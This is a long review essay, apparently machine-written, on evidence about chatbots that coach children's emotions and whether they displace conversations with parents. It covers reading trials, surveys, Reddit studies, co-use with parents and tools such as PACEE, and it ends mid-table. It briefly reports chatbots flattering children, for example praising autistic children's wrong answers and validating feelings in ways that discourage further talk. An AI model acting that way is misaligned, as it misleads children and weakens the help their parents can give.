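In Dong's trial, children who read with a ChatGPT-based partner gained more vocabulary than those who read with a parent. The chatbot kept its feedback emotionally neutral and adjusted its pace to the child, which may suit a child with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) who is used to hearing exasperation. The children may also have learned more words because the chatbot stuck to vocabulary while the parents talked about other things. Because the trial measured language, it cannot show what, if anything, the children missed by having no parent there.

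In the one reading trial that did measure emotional regulation, parents appear to have read with their children, and AI helped train the parents. *AI-Driven Interventions for Neurocognitive, Self-Regulation, and Adaptive Skill Development* (Mitsea, Drigas and Skianis, 2026), a review of 24 randomized trials in ADHD, autism and related conditions, including Dong's, describes the trial differently. It reports that Miao and colleagues used chatbot-based dialogic reading with Chinese children who had ADHD, that the children had fewer impulsive outbursts and cooperated more with their parents, and that the chatbot did as well as professional social workers. But the summary of the trial itself, *Effectiveness of Dialogic Reading Versus Typical Reading on Emotional Regulation of Children* (2026), describes parent–child reading, with AI-assisted training in the method as the alternative to training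 by a social worker.

Because of this difference, the trial is encouraging evidence that software can help spread a good method cheaply, but weak evidence that a child can learn to manage anger by talking to software. The comparison with social workers also needs care, because the chatbot trials in the review had between 16 and 249 participants, and a small trial can easily miss a real difference between two kinds of training.

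### Which trials tested children without the chatbot

Miao and colleagues came closest to the third result, coping in ordinary life, because a child's outbursts and cooperation at home happen without a chatbot responding. In another trial in the review, Park and colleagues gave children with ADHD a voice assistant that helped them through morning routines and homework. The children became more confident that they could monitor and control their own behaviour, but this result reflects how able they felt, and the skill concerned daily tasks more than feelings. Trials of AI-assisted drawing and of AI-based play activities also reported better emotional regulation in children with ADHD, but neither tool was a coaching chatbot.

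The Alongside evaluation followed pupils for three months, but they could use the app throughout, so a pupil who calmed herself could have the same distress score as one who opened the chatbot every evening. The large trials with older users have the same limitation.

Mitsea and colleagues found that most of the trials they reviewed did no long-term monitoring, so those trials can't show whether the skills last. They recommend that researchers report performance on the trained task separately from performance in real life. Another weakness of many digital trials, as of trials of parenting courses, is that participants and parents know who has had the new tool. A convincing trial of a coaching chatbot would remove the app after a couple of months and have teachers rate how pupils handled setbacks, without knowing which pupils had used it. None of the studies reviewed here of chatbots that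 coach minors directly reported such a test. The strongest claim for these chatbots, that they teach children lasting skills, therefore remains a reasonable hypothesis.

### Who stands to gain most

The comparison with a good father is irrelevant for a child whose parents are absent, ill, frightening or at work. The Surgo Health survey found that young people whose caregivers fail to help them are more likely than others to turn to AI. Some young people won't use care even when it is available. Young psychiatric outpatients in Hong Kong said that fear of being judged and of burdening other people held them back from seeking help, according to *From Needs Assessment to Pre-Trial Specification*, but a chatbot can't be shocked or burdened.

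The usual advice at the end of a coaching conversation, to talk to a trusted adult, is useless to a child who has none and could be dangerous if it leads her to confide in a violent parent. For such a child, how the chatbot alerts adults matters more than the quality of the conversation. When a pupil tells the chatbot Alongside that she is worried about someone hurting her, it alerts school staff, who are outside the family and can act. A companion app that comforted her every night but alerted nobody might make her situation easier to bear without changing it.

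Consent rules affect which children get access. The five schools wrote to parents and let them withdraw their child, and none did. If the schools had required a signed form, the children most likely to lose access would have been those whose parents ignore letters or have something to hide. One school excluded all pupils under 13. As Yaacob and colleagues put it, it is an open question whether an unsupervised chatbot would be better than nothing for children whom no service reaches, since none of their studies compared such a system with a supervised one.

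LGBTQ+ teenagers may prefer a chatbot because confiding in a parent can mean coming out to them. Those who used Alongside reported larger falls in distress at three months than other pupils. This is one result from a small group in a study without a control group, and it should be tested in a controlled trial before anyone relies on it. In interviews before REALbot's launch, young people in rural areas also said they felt less anxious talking to something that was not a person.

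Autistic children and teenagers might benefit from practising with a chatbot because they can repeat a mistake without the social consequences they may face with classmates. In another trial that Mitsea's team reviewed, Koegel and colleagues tested Noora, a chatbot that trains people to respond with empathy. Autistic adolescents and adults who used it gave more empathetic answers. Responding to other people's feelings is a different skill from managing one's own, though the two help each other. In the same review, autistic children who wore smart glasses that identified facial expressions improved on a standard measure of everyday social behaviour. The value of practice depends on the feedback, however, and the general-purpose models in the earlier therapy study often praised autistic children's wrong answers, so a tool for this group has to be able to point out when a reply would hurt someone.

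A shy child, or one who freezes when an adult looks at her, may do better in writing than in speech. Feng and colleagues note that text lets people reread and reply in their own time, and Alongside works in more than 30 languages, so a recently arrived pupil can describe a quarrel in her own language. But a child whose difficulty is with language itself has less to gain. In the Beijing study, reading with a chatbot improved comprehension for children whose language was already strong. A parent can understand a pointed finger or half a sentence, while a chatbot that relies on words misses most of that. Software could therefore widen the gap between articulate children and the rest if schools treated it as a substitute for an adult's time.

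### Advice from a coach who doesn't know the family

A parent might object that a chatbot's advice is bound to be generic because it doesn't know the child's circumstances. It might tell a boy to talk to Sam, when any adult in the house would know that Sam's parents are divorcing and that he has been picking on everybody. It might suggest a calm talk with Dad to a girl whose father gets worse when anyone raises a subject after supper. Feng and colleagues cite a trial in which adolescents and young adults often found a chatbot's content irrelevant or too general. In their review, repetitive content was among the main reasons people stopped using chatbots.

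The best reply is that a good coach gives little advice. The nine-year-old's father knew her well, but he still had to ask what had happened and what she could do tomorrow, and the useful ideas were hers. Questions draw out knowledge that the child has and the chatbot lacks. If the chatbot asks, "What usually happens when you talk to your dad about this?", the girl may work out for herself that supper is the wrong time. Some skills, such as slow breathing, finding a more exact word and planning the first sentence of a hard conversation, are also much the same in every family. A school counsellor who has met a pupil only twice gives fairly generic advice too. Alongside lets pupils send their counsellor a summary of a chat, which gives the counsellor a better start.

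This reply is persuasive for a single upset at school, where the child knows most of what matters. It is less persuasive for recurring trouble, or for a quarrel in which the child's account is the problem, as the nine-year-old's was. A longer memory would help the chatbot spot patterns, but it would mean keeping a detailed record of a family's private life. Even then, the chatbot would know the family only through what the child told it.

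## Whether children who confide in chatbots tell their parents less

A chatbot knows a family only through what the child types, but parents also depend on what a child tells them, and more so as she grows up and spends more of the day out of their sight. If she takes her worries to a chatbot, her parents may hear fewer of them. That worry about displacement contains three separate claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

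- **Lost time.** A child who spends her evenings with a chatbot spends less time with her parents. To confirm this, researchers would have to record both in the same families and find that parent and child talk less in the months when she uses the chatbot more.
- **Lost disclosure.** She tells her parents less about her feelings. Confirming this would take a count of what she told them before and after she started using the chatbot, ideally with lots deciding which children got access first. Only worries she would otherwise have taken to a parent count.
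- **Lost knowledge.** Parents who hear less are less able to help. Researchers could ask parent and child separately what had troubled the child that week, and then see whether the parents who had missed more also responded less well.

A child who uses a chatbot might spend less time with their parents, tell them less, or leave them knowing less about the child's life, and any of these can happen without the others. A boy who confides in a chatbot at midnight loses no time with his parents, who are asleep, but he may have nothing left to tell them at breakfast. A girl who role-plays with a companion chatbot all evening may still tell her mother about every quarrel. Parents also learn of trouble from teachers and siblings, so they may know about a problem their child hasn't mentioned.

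*Facilitators and Barriers of Adolescent Self‐Disclosure Across Different Confidants*, a small study of 12 adolescents and 23 parents, found that the adolescents confided most in their mothers, followed by friends, psychologists and fathers. A warm relationship made confiding easier, as did spending time together, which gave the adolescents an opening.

Researchers could ask users whether a chatbot has taken the place of people, as Xiao (2026) did with 843 Chinese adults aged 18 to 29 in *Companion-oriented AI chatbot use and loneliness among Chinese emerging adults*. The answers are impressions, since users can't be sure what they would have done without the chatbot.

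### Time with parents

The clearest evidence that screen time takes the place of family talk concerns toddlers. Brushe, Haag and colleagues (2024), in *Screen Time and Parent-Child Talk*, studied children between 12 and 36 months old. Children heard fewer words from adults, made fewer sounds and had fewer back-and-forth exchanges with every additional minute of screen time.

Slightly older children show a similar pattern. *Screen Use, Child Development and Family Involvement in Children Aged 2–7 Years*, a review, describes work by Gath and colleagues in which children who watched more television were less close to their parents (a correlation of −0.29, or about 8% of the variation in closeness), as were those who used electronic devices more (−0.37, or about 14%). Poorer interaction, meaning less storytelling, fewer sustained conversations and less teaching of new words, helped explain the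 link with television but not the link with devices. The device link may have other causes, such as quarrels over the device or parents who were less close to begin with.

A cartoon fills time in which a toddler might have talked, but confiding in a chatbot is usually brief. In the keystroke logs of young Americans, children sought support for sadness, anxiety or loneliness on only about 3% of the days they used a chatbot. A ten-minute chat about a chemistry test can't take much time away from family. It is more plausible that chatbots displace family time for heavy users of companion chatbots, such as a child who, according to a parent's online post, talked to Character.AI for three hours a night.

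Parents' devices also interrupt their time with their children, which psychologists call *technoference*. *Parental technoference and preschoolers' emotional and behavioral problems* (Özcan, 2026) covers 518 Turkish children aged 5 and 6. Parents reported how often technology interrupted them and their child, and teachers rated the children. Children who were interrupted more tended to have weaker self-regulation, and those with weaker self-regulation tended to have more emotional and behavioural problems. Because parents and teachers answered separately, the link does not depend on one person's outlook. But it was small, with a one-standard-deviation rise in interruptions corresponding, through self-regulation, to 0.078 of a standard deviation more problems. The study also measured everyone only once, so a difficult child may have driven the parent to the phone. Still, a child whose father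 is always on his phone may take a worry to her own phone as a result.

The best test of whether time lost to a screen makes older children less close to their parents comes from research on social media. In *Social Media Use and the Quality of Family Relationships*, Nobakht, Wichstrøm and Steinsbekk (2026) followed 979 young people in Trondheim, Norway, from age 10 to 20, assessing them every two years. Earlier studies had mostly compared heavy users with light users, whose families may differ in many other ways. Nobakht and colleagues instead compared each family with its own average, testing whether teenagers who used social media more than usual for them were less close to their parents than usual two years later.

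They ran 26 such analyses, covering how often teenagers and parents checked social media, how much teenagers posted and the screen time recorded on their iPhones. The family measures were closeness, conflict, attachment and how well the family functioned. Four links passed the usual threshold for significance, but none survived a correction for the number of tests. Three of the four were consistent with displacement. Children who checked social media or posted more than usual at 12 felt slightly less close to their parents at 14 (β = −0.14 and −0.13), and teenagers whose parents checked it more than usual when the teenagers were 14 felt less secure with them at 16 (β = −0.13). In the fourth, however, more checking by children at 12 predicted more secure behaviour towards a parent at 14.

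This is fairly strong evidence that ordinary social media use does not make families less close by taking up time. It cannot rule out a loss of closeness lasting a few months between study visits, and it applies to chatbots only by analogy. Nobakht and colleagues describe a view in which families fit a new medium into their routines and resume talking when the phone is put away. But a child whose worry a chatbot has already answered may have less to talk about. Any harm would then come from the chatbot taking over the parents' role in helping with worries, which measures of time would miss.

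### Asking a parent or asking ChatGPT

In an experiment at Uppsala University in Sweden, published by Kim Astor, Gustaf Gredebäck and colleagues in 2026, 70 children chose whether a parent or ChatGPT would answer each of 21 questions. SmarterArticles' *Mum or the Machine* (2026) describes the experiment in detail. Half the children were 6 and half were 8. They could reach the parent, who was in a nearby room, by smartphone, or use ChatGPT's voice mode on an iPad. Only the chosen source replied, and the researchers muted the microphones so that neither the parent nor ChatGPT would hear when the child had chosen the other.

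The children answered seven questions of each of three types. The scores below run from −7, for a child who always chose the parent, to +7, for one who always chose ChatGPT.

| Questions about | Example | Age 6 | Age 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | How far is it to the moon? | 2.23 | 2.09 |
| Other people | What does it mean if someone looks at you a lot but doesn't speak? | 2.74 | 2.83 |
| The child's own life | What was my first word? | −2.60 | −4.26 |

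A score of 2.74 means that the average child took about five of the seven questions to ChatGPT. The researchers had predicted that children would take factual questions to ChatGPT and questions about themselves to their parents. They made no prediction for questions about other people, because children might think that only a person could answer them, or might expect them to have a correct answer. The children treated questions about other people much like factual questions, such as those about the moon.

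The preference for facts fits the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Children's Trust in Technology* (2026), which reports that by age 7 children prefer smart devices to the people around them, including parents and teachers, as a source of facts. Most of the Swedish children (82%) thought ChatGPT could make mistakes. One said, "The AI knows more about everything, but my mom knows more about me."

The study measured whom children chose to ask for answers, which is not the same as whom they confide in. The researchers supplied the questions, so no child had to reveal anything, and none of the children were upset. The questions about the child's own life tested who would know the answer, and ChatGPT was unlikely to know a child's first word, so the responses do not show that children would rather share their feelings with a parent. The children also chatted with ChatGPT for about five minutes beforehand,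 which may have made it more attractive, and they were not asked to explain their choices. All of them came from one university city.

The result on other people is relevant to confiding because many worries include a question about someone else. The nine-year-old left out at lunch needed to know why her friend had done it. When her father asked her the same question, they began talking about the friendship as well as the hurt. If she had already asked a chatbot why a friend might do that, she could have had a sensible answer without telling anyone it had happened to her.

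### What teenagers and parents write online

Two studies from 2026 examined Reddit posts in which teenagers explain why they confide in chatbots. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts that seemed to come from teenagers or concern their lives. The posters said that parents might be busy, friends might not know what to say, and professional help took time to arrange. With a chatbot, they did not have to wait for permission or an appointment, and nobody judged them. Namvarpour and colleagues suggest that this particularly suits teenagers, who still need support but want it without depending on adults.

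Some posts directly describe chatbots displacing other activities and relationships. One user was on the chatbot almost every day and was giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people. Another wrote that the chatbot gave them most of what they wanted, which made it harder for real people to meet their expectations. A third felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, even though they knew the chatbot was not real.

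These accounts show that such things happen but not how often. The researchers searched for words that suggest attachment, distress and overuse, and told the language model that extracted the quotations to prioritise dependence and the replacement of human support, so contented occasional users were unlikely to appear. The team also used a classifier to infer age from the text. When they checked it, about 95% of the posts it labelled as written by teenagers were correctly labelled, but it missed about a quarter of the posts that teenagers wrote.

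Berkane, Bischops and colleagues (2026), in *What Parents Can See*, compared 1,489 posts from two forums for teenagers with 139 from six forums for parents, all about young people who used AI for company, emotional support, role-play or romance. Teenagers and parents mentioned chatbots displacing other relationships about equally often, in 8.8% and 9.4% of posts respectively. Teenagers wrote that chatbots took time and confidences away from friends, parents and partners. One told parents and friends nothing, "only ChatGPT". Parents, by contrast, mostly feared that their child would stop talking to them. One asked why a child would bring anything to a parent who might refuse when an AI companion never will.

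That parent is right about the difference, but a chatbot's agreeableness may not be its main appeal. Teenagers in both studies stress that it is available when they want it and doesn't judge them. Parents can try to be less judgmental, but it is harder for them to be available at all hours.

The share for parents is only a rough guide because it rests on 13 posts. Sorting posts by displacement was also difficult, and the language model that did most of the sorting agreed only moderately with the human coders. People who post about AI companions on Reddit are not typical of families. The comparison is most useful for showing what each group leaves out. Teenagers named emotional support as a benefit in 27% of their posts and parents in 5% of theirs. Loneliness comes up often in teenagers' posts but hardly ever in parents'.

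### What parents do not know

Berkane and colleagues think parents notice chatbot use that has obvious signs, such as a child who is tired after hours of use at night, or sexual messages in the log. A complaint about a fight with a friend looks like any other conversation, so a parent can search a phone and find nothing that seems worth discussing. Parents mostly described restricting use (39% of their posts) or supervising it (37%), and neither is likely to reveal that a child is unhappy about a friend.

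Even parents who know about chatbots may be wrong about whether their own child uses them. The University of Oulu in Finland surveyed parents before a workshop on AI for children aged 10 to 12. Only one parent believed their child had ever used AI, but the research showed that the children used it regularly and in varied ways. This finding is about AI use in general, and parents probably know even less about what their children confide.

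McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) surveyed a national sample of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025 for *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*. About a fifth had sought a chatbot's advice when upset. Of those who had, 63.3% had told nobody about it, 28.0% had told a friend and 16.4% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or doctor. The sample included 184 such users, 78 of them adults aged 18 to 21, but secrecy did not differ significantly by age.

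The 63.3% had not told anyone about the chatbot, but they may still have talked to someone about their troubles. A girl could tell her mother everything about a bad week without mentioning that she had asked ChatGPT about it first, just as she might not mention a web search. The figure does not show that parents know less about their child, but it does show that they rarely know a chatbot is advising the child, which matters because they cannot correct advice they have not heard about.

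A chatbot could also keep parents ignorant by removing the signs that something is wrong. The father in the earlier example knew to ask because his daughter walked past the biscuits. If a chatbot had cheered her up on the bus, she might have taken one. That would be a good result if the trouble was over. But if her friend shut her out every day and the chatbot comforted her every afternoon, her father could go for weeks without a reason to ask.

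A 16-year-old who keeps a crush to herself loses little, and learning what to keep private is part of growing up. Not telling a parent is most harmful when the trouble is serious or long-lasting. Some of the teenagers in Berkane's sample relied on a chatbot to get through suicidal thoughts, and one asked during an outage how to hold them back. A parent who does not know about this cannot call a doctor or stay nearby. Berkane and colleagues also cite research in which parents treated a single mention of suicide or flirting as high risk, while specialists looked for patterns over time, which parents cannot do if they see only an occasional fragment of a conversation.

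### Studies that follow chatbot users over time

Longitudinal research could show whether relationships change after someone starts to use a chatbot. Most of it so far concerns adults or students.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who kept using it had lower well-being, and less interaction with other people helped to explain the link. This fits the idea that chatbots displace contact with other people, but almost two-thirds of the users had dropped out, and those who stayed may have been unusually attached to the app. The finding is also weak evidence about parents, because it concerns interaction with people in general.

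A three-wave study of vocational college students, *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, found that those who felt more supported by chatbots at the second wave were less lonely at the third. But feeling supported also predicted more anxiety about dealing with people, and that anxiety predicted more loneliness later. The researchers tried to fit the type of model that Nobakht's team used, which separates changes within a person from differences between people, but could not get a usable result. Some of these links may therefore only reflect existing differences between lonelier or more anxious students and the others.

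Randomized trials deal with that problem better. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or on relationships with other people. Users who wanted more social contact tended to see the companion as more human, and users who saw it as more human reported that it affected their dealings with people more. Four weeks after the trial, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion.

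Fang and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, ran a larger trial in which 981 adults used ChatGPT for four weeks, randomly assigned to text or one of two voices and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. People assigned to personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those with open-ended conversations, but tended to depend less on the chatbot emotionally. Across groups, people who used it more each day were lonelier, depended on it more and socialised less with other people.

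The last result is the trial's weakest evidence for displacement, though it is the one most often cited. The researchers decided how people talked to the chatbot and about what, but participants chose how long to spend on it, so lonely people may have chatted for longer. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. The result on personal topics does come from random assignment and is more relevant to children who confide in chatbots, although the effect was small and the trial lasted only four weeks.

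Neither trial found that a few weeks with a chatbot changed adults' relationships much on average. In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people with an agreeable chatbot spent as much time with others as before. But adults have settled relationships, and most no longer live with the people who taught them to manage their feelings. A 12-year-old still lives with those people, so she has more to lose from telling them less, but she also sees them every day.

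Huang and colleagues' *AI Technology Panic* (2024), listed in the scoping review *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, followed adolescents to test whether mental health problems lead to dependence on AI or the reverse. Mental health problems predicted later dependence, but dependence did not predict later mental health problems. The study covered dependence on AI in general and did not measure how close the adolescents were to their parents. None of the longitudinal studies described here measured both under-18s' use of chatbots and what they told their parents.

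### When parents were already distant

If a survey found that children who confide in chatbots tell their parents less, the chatbots might be the cause, or the children might have turned to them because they could not talk to their parents.

An invented example illustrates the second possibility. Suppose 100 children with distant parents tell them one worry a month and 100 children with close parents tell them five, whether or not they use a chatbot. If 40 children with distant parents confide in a chatbot and only 10 with close parents do, the 50 who confide will tell their parents an average of 1.8 worries a month, and the other 150 will tell them 3.4. The survey would show that children who confide in chatbots tell their parents about half as much, even though chatbots had not changed how much any child told their parents.

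There is evidence that family distance and chatbot use go together. *Emotional Intelligence and Adolescents' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Piombo, La Grutta and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 170 adolescents aged 13 to 17 and 175 parents in southern Italy. Adolescents with more *authoritative* parents, who combine warmth with rules and discussion, used AI less and trusted it less than those with more *authoritarian* parents, who rely on strict control with little discussion. Among 47 parent-child pairs, a group of adolescents who used AI more and trusted it more also had more authoritarian parents, less support and less confidence in handling emotions.

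Piombo's measure of use covered schoolwork and general information as well as advice on how to behave, so heavy users did not necessarily confide in AI. The measure of trust included an item closer to confiding, about whether AI gives better advice than one's family, but a teenager with harsh parents might have good reason to agree with it.

*Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence* found that adolescents who reported emotional abuse depended more on AI, and that anxiety explained a small part of this link. The researchers think these adolescents may look for a listener that is predictable and does not judge, but they did not measure whether the adolescents used AI for comfort, so this is a guess. Kim and colleagues similarly found that adolescents who preferred a chatbot with a friend's voice had weaker family relationships.

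If this explanation is right, the chatbot hardly reduces what these children tell their parents, because they were already telling them little. A child may even be safer if an abusive parent hears less. For that child, it matters more whether the chatbot replaces a teacher, an aunt or a doctor. McBain's survey is somewhat reassuring about doctors, because young people who had talked to one about their mental health in the past six months were more likely to have asked a chatbot for advice. They probably used both because they were struggling.

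These studies all measured each participant only once, so they can neither prove nor rule out that confiding in a chatbot displaces confiding in parents. Distance from a parent could also lead a child to a chatbot, and both could happen in the same family. A boy whose mother dismisses his worries might start taking them to a chatbot. She then hears fewer of them, assumes he is fine and asks less often, which he takes as proof that she was never interested. The distance a survey found between them would be both a cause and a result of his chatbot use.

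To tell whether chatbots displace conversations with parents or children with distant parents are more likely to confide in chatbots, researchers would need to know how much children told their parents before they had a chatbot. If distant parents are the whole explanation, then among children from equally close families, those who start using chatbots should go on telling their parents as much as those who don't. A drop among children whose parents had been close and attentive would be much harder to explain without displacement. Because most children in some countries already use chatbots, such a study would probably have to start with children of 8 or 9, or follow children in families or schools that delay access for some of them.

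### Rehearsing with a chatbot before telling someone

A child may also use a chatbot to prepare for telling a person. One user in Namvarpour's sample practised romantic conversations with a chatbot and gained the confidence to tell a crush how they felt. Another found it easier to describe panic through a role-play scene than to explain it directly to anyone. A teenager in Berkane's sample talked through past events with a chatbot and recognised that what they had thought of as bullying had been sexual assault. People can hardly ask for the right help until they can name what happened to them, but it is not clear from the account whether this teenager went on to tell anyone.

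Such cases seem to be uncommon, or at least people seldom post about them. Only 8 of the 1,489 posts from the teenagers' forums mentioned practising social skills, compared with 131 that mentioned displacement. The posts may undercount practice, since a girl who asks a chatbot how to start a conversation, and then has it, may see no reason to write about it. Records of what children type suggest that preparation is more common. In the keystroke study, 15% of the young Americans had asked for help with a real conversation, though the logs could not show whether the conversation then took place.

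Confiding in a chatbot may not always lead children to talk to their parents. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, adults who had just talked to an agreeable chatbot felt that they had talked the matter through enough. A child who feels that way may put off telling her mother and then never do it. A chatbot can give her a next step by asking when she will see her mother and what she will say first, but if it tells her she has every right to be upset, she may feel no need to talk further.

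Rehearsing with a chatbot can also help a child sort out a problem without her parents hearing about it. A 13-year-old whose friends went to a film without her might work out with a chatbot what to say to one of them, say it the next morning, and make up. If her mother asks about her day, she can truthfully answer that it was fine. She has practised talking to a friend, which teenagers need to learn, and her mother has missed nothing urgent. But her mother doesn't know that this group sometimes leaves her daughter out. She would have known if the girl had asked the chatbot how to tell her. The 15% in the keystroke study includes conversations with friends as well as with parents, so it is not clear which kind children usually prepare for.

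## Using a chatbot together with a parent

If the 13-year-old had sat with her mother while using the chatbot to work out what to say to her friend, her mother would have learned that the group sometimes leaves the girl out, and could have questioned the chatbot's suggestions. Researchers call it *shared use* or joint media engagement when a parent and child use a medium together and talk about it. A parent who cooks while the child types across the room is not doing this.

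Suppose the nine-year-old had typed her lunch-table story with her father next to her, and the chatbot had replied that a real friend wouldn't treat her like that. Her father could interpret the reply by pointing out that the chatbot has never met her friend and knows only the four sentences she typed. He could correct it by saying that neither of them knows yet why the friend did it. He could connect it with her own life by reminding her of a quarrel last summer that ended after two days. And he could follow up by asking how lunch went or talking to her teacher.

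Using a chatbot together makes more sense when a parent doesn't know how to begin a conversation about feelings, or when the child will ask a chatbot anyway and needs practice in judging its answers. A parent who can already talk with the child about feelings may not need the chatbot. One drawback is that a child may hold back in front of a parent things she would type alone.

### What an adult adds to a screen

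Most research on shared use concerns television and apps, and children under 7. *Does adult-child co-use during digital media use improve children's learning* (Taylor, Sala and colleagues, 2024) combined 17 experiments with 1,288 participants in total. Children up to age 6 learned slightly more from a screen when an adult used it with them (g = 0.198, or about a fifth of a standard deviation). The average child with an adult would do better than about 58% of children without one. The plausible range for g was 0.06 to 0.34, so the benefit could be trivial or moderate.

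The experiments measured whether children learned the material on the screen, which is quite different from learning to manage anger. They were also too small to show which kinds of adult involvement worked best. Taylor and colleagues suggest that adults help by directing the child's attention, asking questions, discussing how characters feel and correcting misunderstandings. Adults can do some of this after the screen is off. In one study Taylor and colleagues describe, 5-year-olds gave a better account of a film if their mothers had used such techniques with them afterwards.

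Another study in their review dealt more directly with emotional learning. Parents in four Middle Eastern countries watched 13 episodes of a programme about feelings with their 4- to 6-year-olds over four weeks. The parents reported that they and their children had learned words for emotions and ways of handling them. But nobody tested the children or checked whether families had followed the instructions.

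Watching together doesn't guarantee a useful conversation. *Using Wearable Video Cameras to Assess Screen Use Contexts in Preschool-Aged Children* reports on about six hours of recorded viewing by preschoolers, about a third of it shared with someone else. The shared programmes scored lower for educational value than those the children watched alone (1.3 stars against 2.7) and higher for violence and scariness (2.0 against 0.9). Perhaps the children often joined in with whatever an older person had chosen. The pilot covered only nine programmes, so one film could have shifted the averages a good deal.

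Phones are also hard to share, because the screen is small and one person holds it. Taylor and colleagues cite a review in which some parents "helped" by pushing the child's hand away or taking the device. But better design can encourage better conversation. *Features of digital media which influence social interactions between adults and children* combined 15 experiments covering 627 pairs of a parent and a child aged 2 to 7. Design features of products such as apps and e-books had a medium effect on how the pairs interacted (g = 0.56) and a large one on the quality of the parents' language (g = 1.1). A chatbot that asked both parent and child a question might therefore prompt more talk than one that addressed only the child.

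Researchers have seldom tried to teach parents to use screens with their children. *Effect of parent-focused interventions for screen use on developmental outcomes* (Machell, Ewin and colleagues, 2026) covers ten randomized trials of programmes that help parents manage the screen use of children under 6. Eight aimed to reduce screen time, one dealt with screens before bed and one with what children watched. Parent-reported social and emotional problems fell by about a third of a standard deviation, but none of the trials focused mainly on shared use.

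### Daniel Tiger and the habit of talking

The best-known experiment on shared viewing and emotional skills used *Daniel Tiger's Neighborhood*, an American cartoon in which a young tiger faces situations such as his first day at school or an injection at the doctor's. Eric Rasmussen of Texas Tech University and his colleagues published it in 2016. According to Watson's *Watching Right TV Shows Can Help Kids Develop Social Skills*, they divided 127 children aged 2 to 6, about two-thirds of them from low-income families, into four groups. One group watched with a parent and often discussed the programme, one watched with a parent without discussing it, one watched without a parent, and the fourth watched a nature documentary.

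The children saw an episode a day for two weeks. Researchers then asked parents about their child's empathy and had the children identify emotions in pictures of faces. To measure the children's confidence with other people, the researchers had two frog puppets make opposite statements, such as that they were good or bad at making friends, and each child chose the frog that was more like them.

The programme improved empathy, emotion recognition and confidence in children whose parents regularly talked with them about television. The gains were clearest among 2- to 4-year-olds and children from low-income families. But how much parents talked with their children during the two weeks made no difference.

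The researchers could decide who watched Daniel Tiger but not which families had a habit of discussing television, so the experiment cannot show that the habit caused that last result. Parents who discuss television probably also talk more with their children about quarrels, grandparents and nursery, any of which might explain why their children got more from the programme. Still, the finding fits the idea that a child who has often heard "Why do you think he's cross?" asks the same question when watching alone. If that also holds for chatbots, a few supervised sessions would help less than years of ordinary conversation about what children see on screens.

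Children can sometimes learn without a parent's commentary. Watson also describes a study in which two autistic 5-year-old boys watched episodes about trying new food and stopping play when asked. No adult prompted them or mentioned the programme, and both learned the skills. The researchers had started with five children but left out one who lost interest and two whose parents practised the skills with them at home. A cartoon can demonstrate the right way to do these things, but a falling-out with a friend seldom has one right answer, so an adult who knows both children has more to add.

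### Telling a story with a parent, a chatbot or both

For *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot*, Kim, Chin and colleagues (2025) invited 23 children aged 5 and 6 to a laboratory, each with a parent. The chatbot, Fluffo, ran on GPT-4 and appeared on screen as a red panda. Each child drew a picture with the parent and then told a story about it for up to ten minutes with Fluffo, with the parent, and with both together.

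The children wore a cap that uses near-infrared light to track blood oxygen in the brain, which indicates how active different areas are. The researchers focused on areas at the front of the brain, including the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, which people use to work out what someone else is thinking. Afterwards the children answered questions about what Fluffo and their parent could do. On a scale from 0 to 5, they gave Fluffo an average of 4.0 for abilities such as seeing and hearing, and their parents 4.95.

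Children who credited the chatbot Fluffo with more abilities, such as seeing and hearing, tended to have more activity in the right dorsomedial area than other children when they were alone with it (a correlation of 0.68), but less when a parent was there too (−0.66). Kim and colleagues think that a child who believes the chatbot can see and hear works harder to guess what it has in mind, and that a parent makes this easier by explaining odd replies.

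The result is interesting but fragile. Only 18 children produced usable recordings. The joint session always came last, when Fluffo was no longer new, so the children may have been calmer because they were used to it rather than because a parent was there. The calculation also compared each session with the child's average over all three, so a child with high activity in one session would tend to show low activity in another. The two correlations are therefore partly the same finding.

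Kim and colleagues also found that children with more activity in this area while alone with Fluffo said they felt more scared at the end. They had not planned this test or corrected it for the number of comparisons, and they asked about mood only once, after the joint session. Most children were hardly scared.

The children exchanged turns more than four times as often with a parent as with the chatbot Fluffo. Adding the parent to Fluffo's session did not raise the rate, perhaps because a researcher checked each of Fluffo's replies before the children heard it, which would slow any conversation. When asked whom they would like to tell a story with next time, 10 of the 20 children who answered chose Fluffo and the parent together, 6 chose Fluffo alone and 3 chose the parent alone. At least at this age, children still seem to enjoy telling stories with a chatbot when a parent joins in.

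### Software that prompts the parent

A chatbot can also support the parent and leave the talking to them. The earlier reading trial with Chinese children who had ADHD used AI to help train parents beforehand. *PACEE* describes an assistant of the same name that helps during the conversation. Its designers, most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, first interviewed five kindergarten teachers and five parents of children aged 3 to 6. The parents knew roughly what good coaching involved but often had no idea what to say next. They all wanted to keep the main role.

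A parent and child start by choosing a situation, such as performing on stage. The parent then leads the child through five stages based on Gottman's coaching steps:

1. Remember a similar event, or imagine one.
2. Name the feeling and discuss what caused it.
3. Sympathise.
4. Think about the good and bad sides of what the child felt.
5. Agree on limits and look for a solution.

PACEE transcribes the conversation as the parent and child talk, and updates its advice to the parent every half minute. It can draw the scene for a child who has trouble picturing it, and speak a line aloud if the parent asks. Afterwards it reports on how the parent handled each stage. It also builds a profile of the child's emotional abilities from these conversations and an interview with the parent, and shows where the two sources disagree.

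For the evaluation, 16 parents and their children, aged 4 to 6, spent two hours in a laboratory. Each pair discussed one situation with PACEE and another with Doubao, a popular Chinese chatbot that the parent could consult by voice. The five coaching stages were displayed both times, so the comparison tested PACEE's extra help and not the stages themselves.

| Average per conversation | With PACEE | With Doubao |
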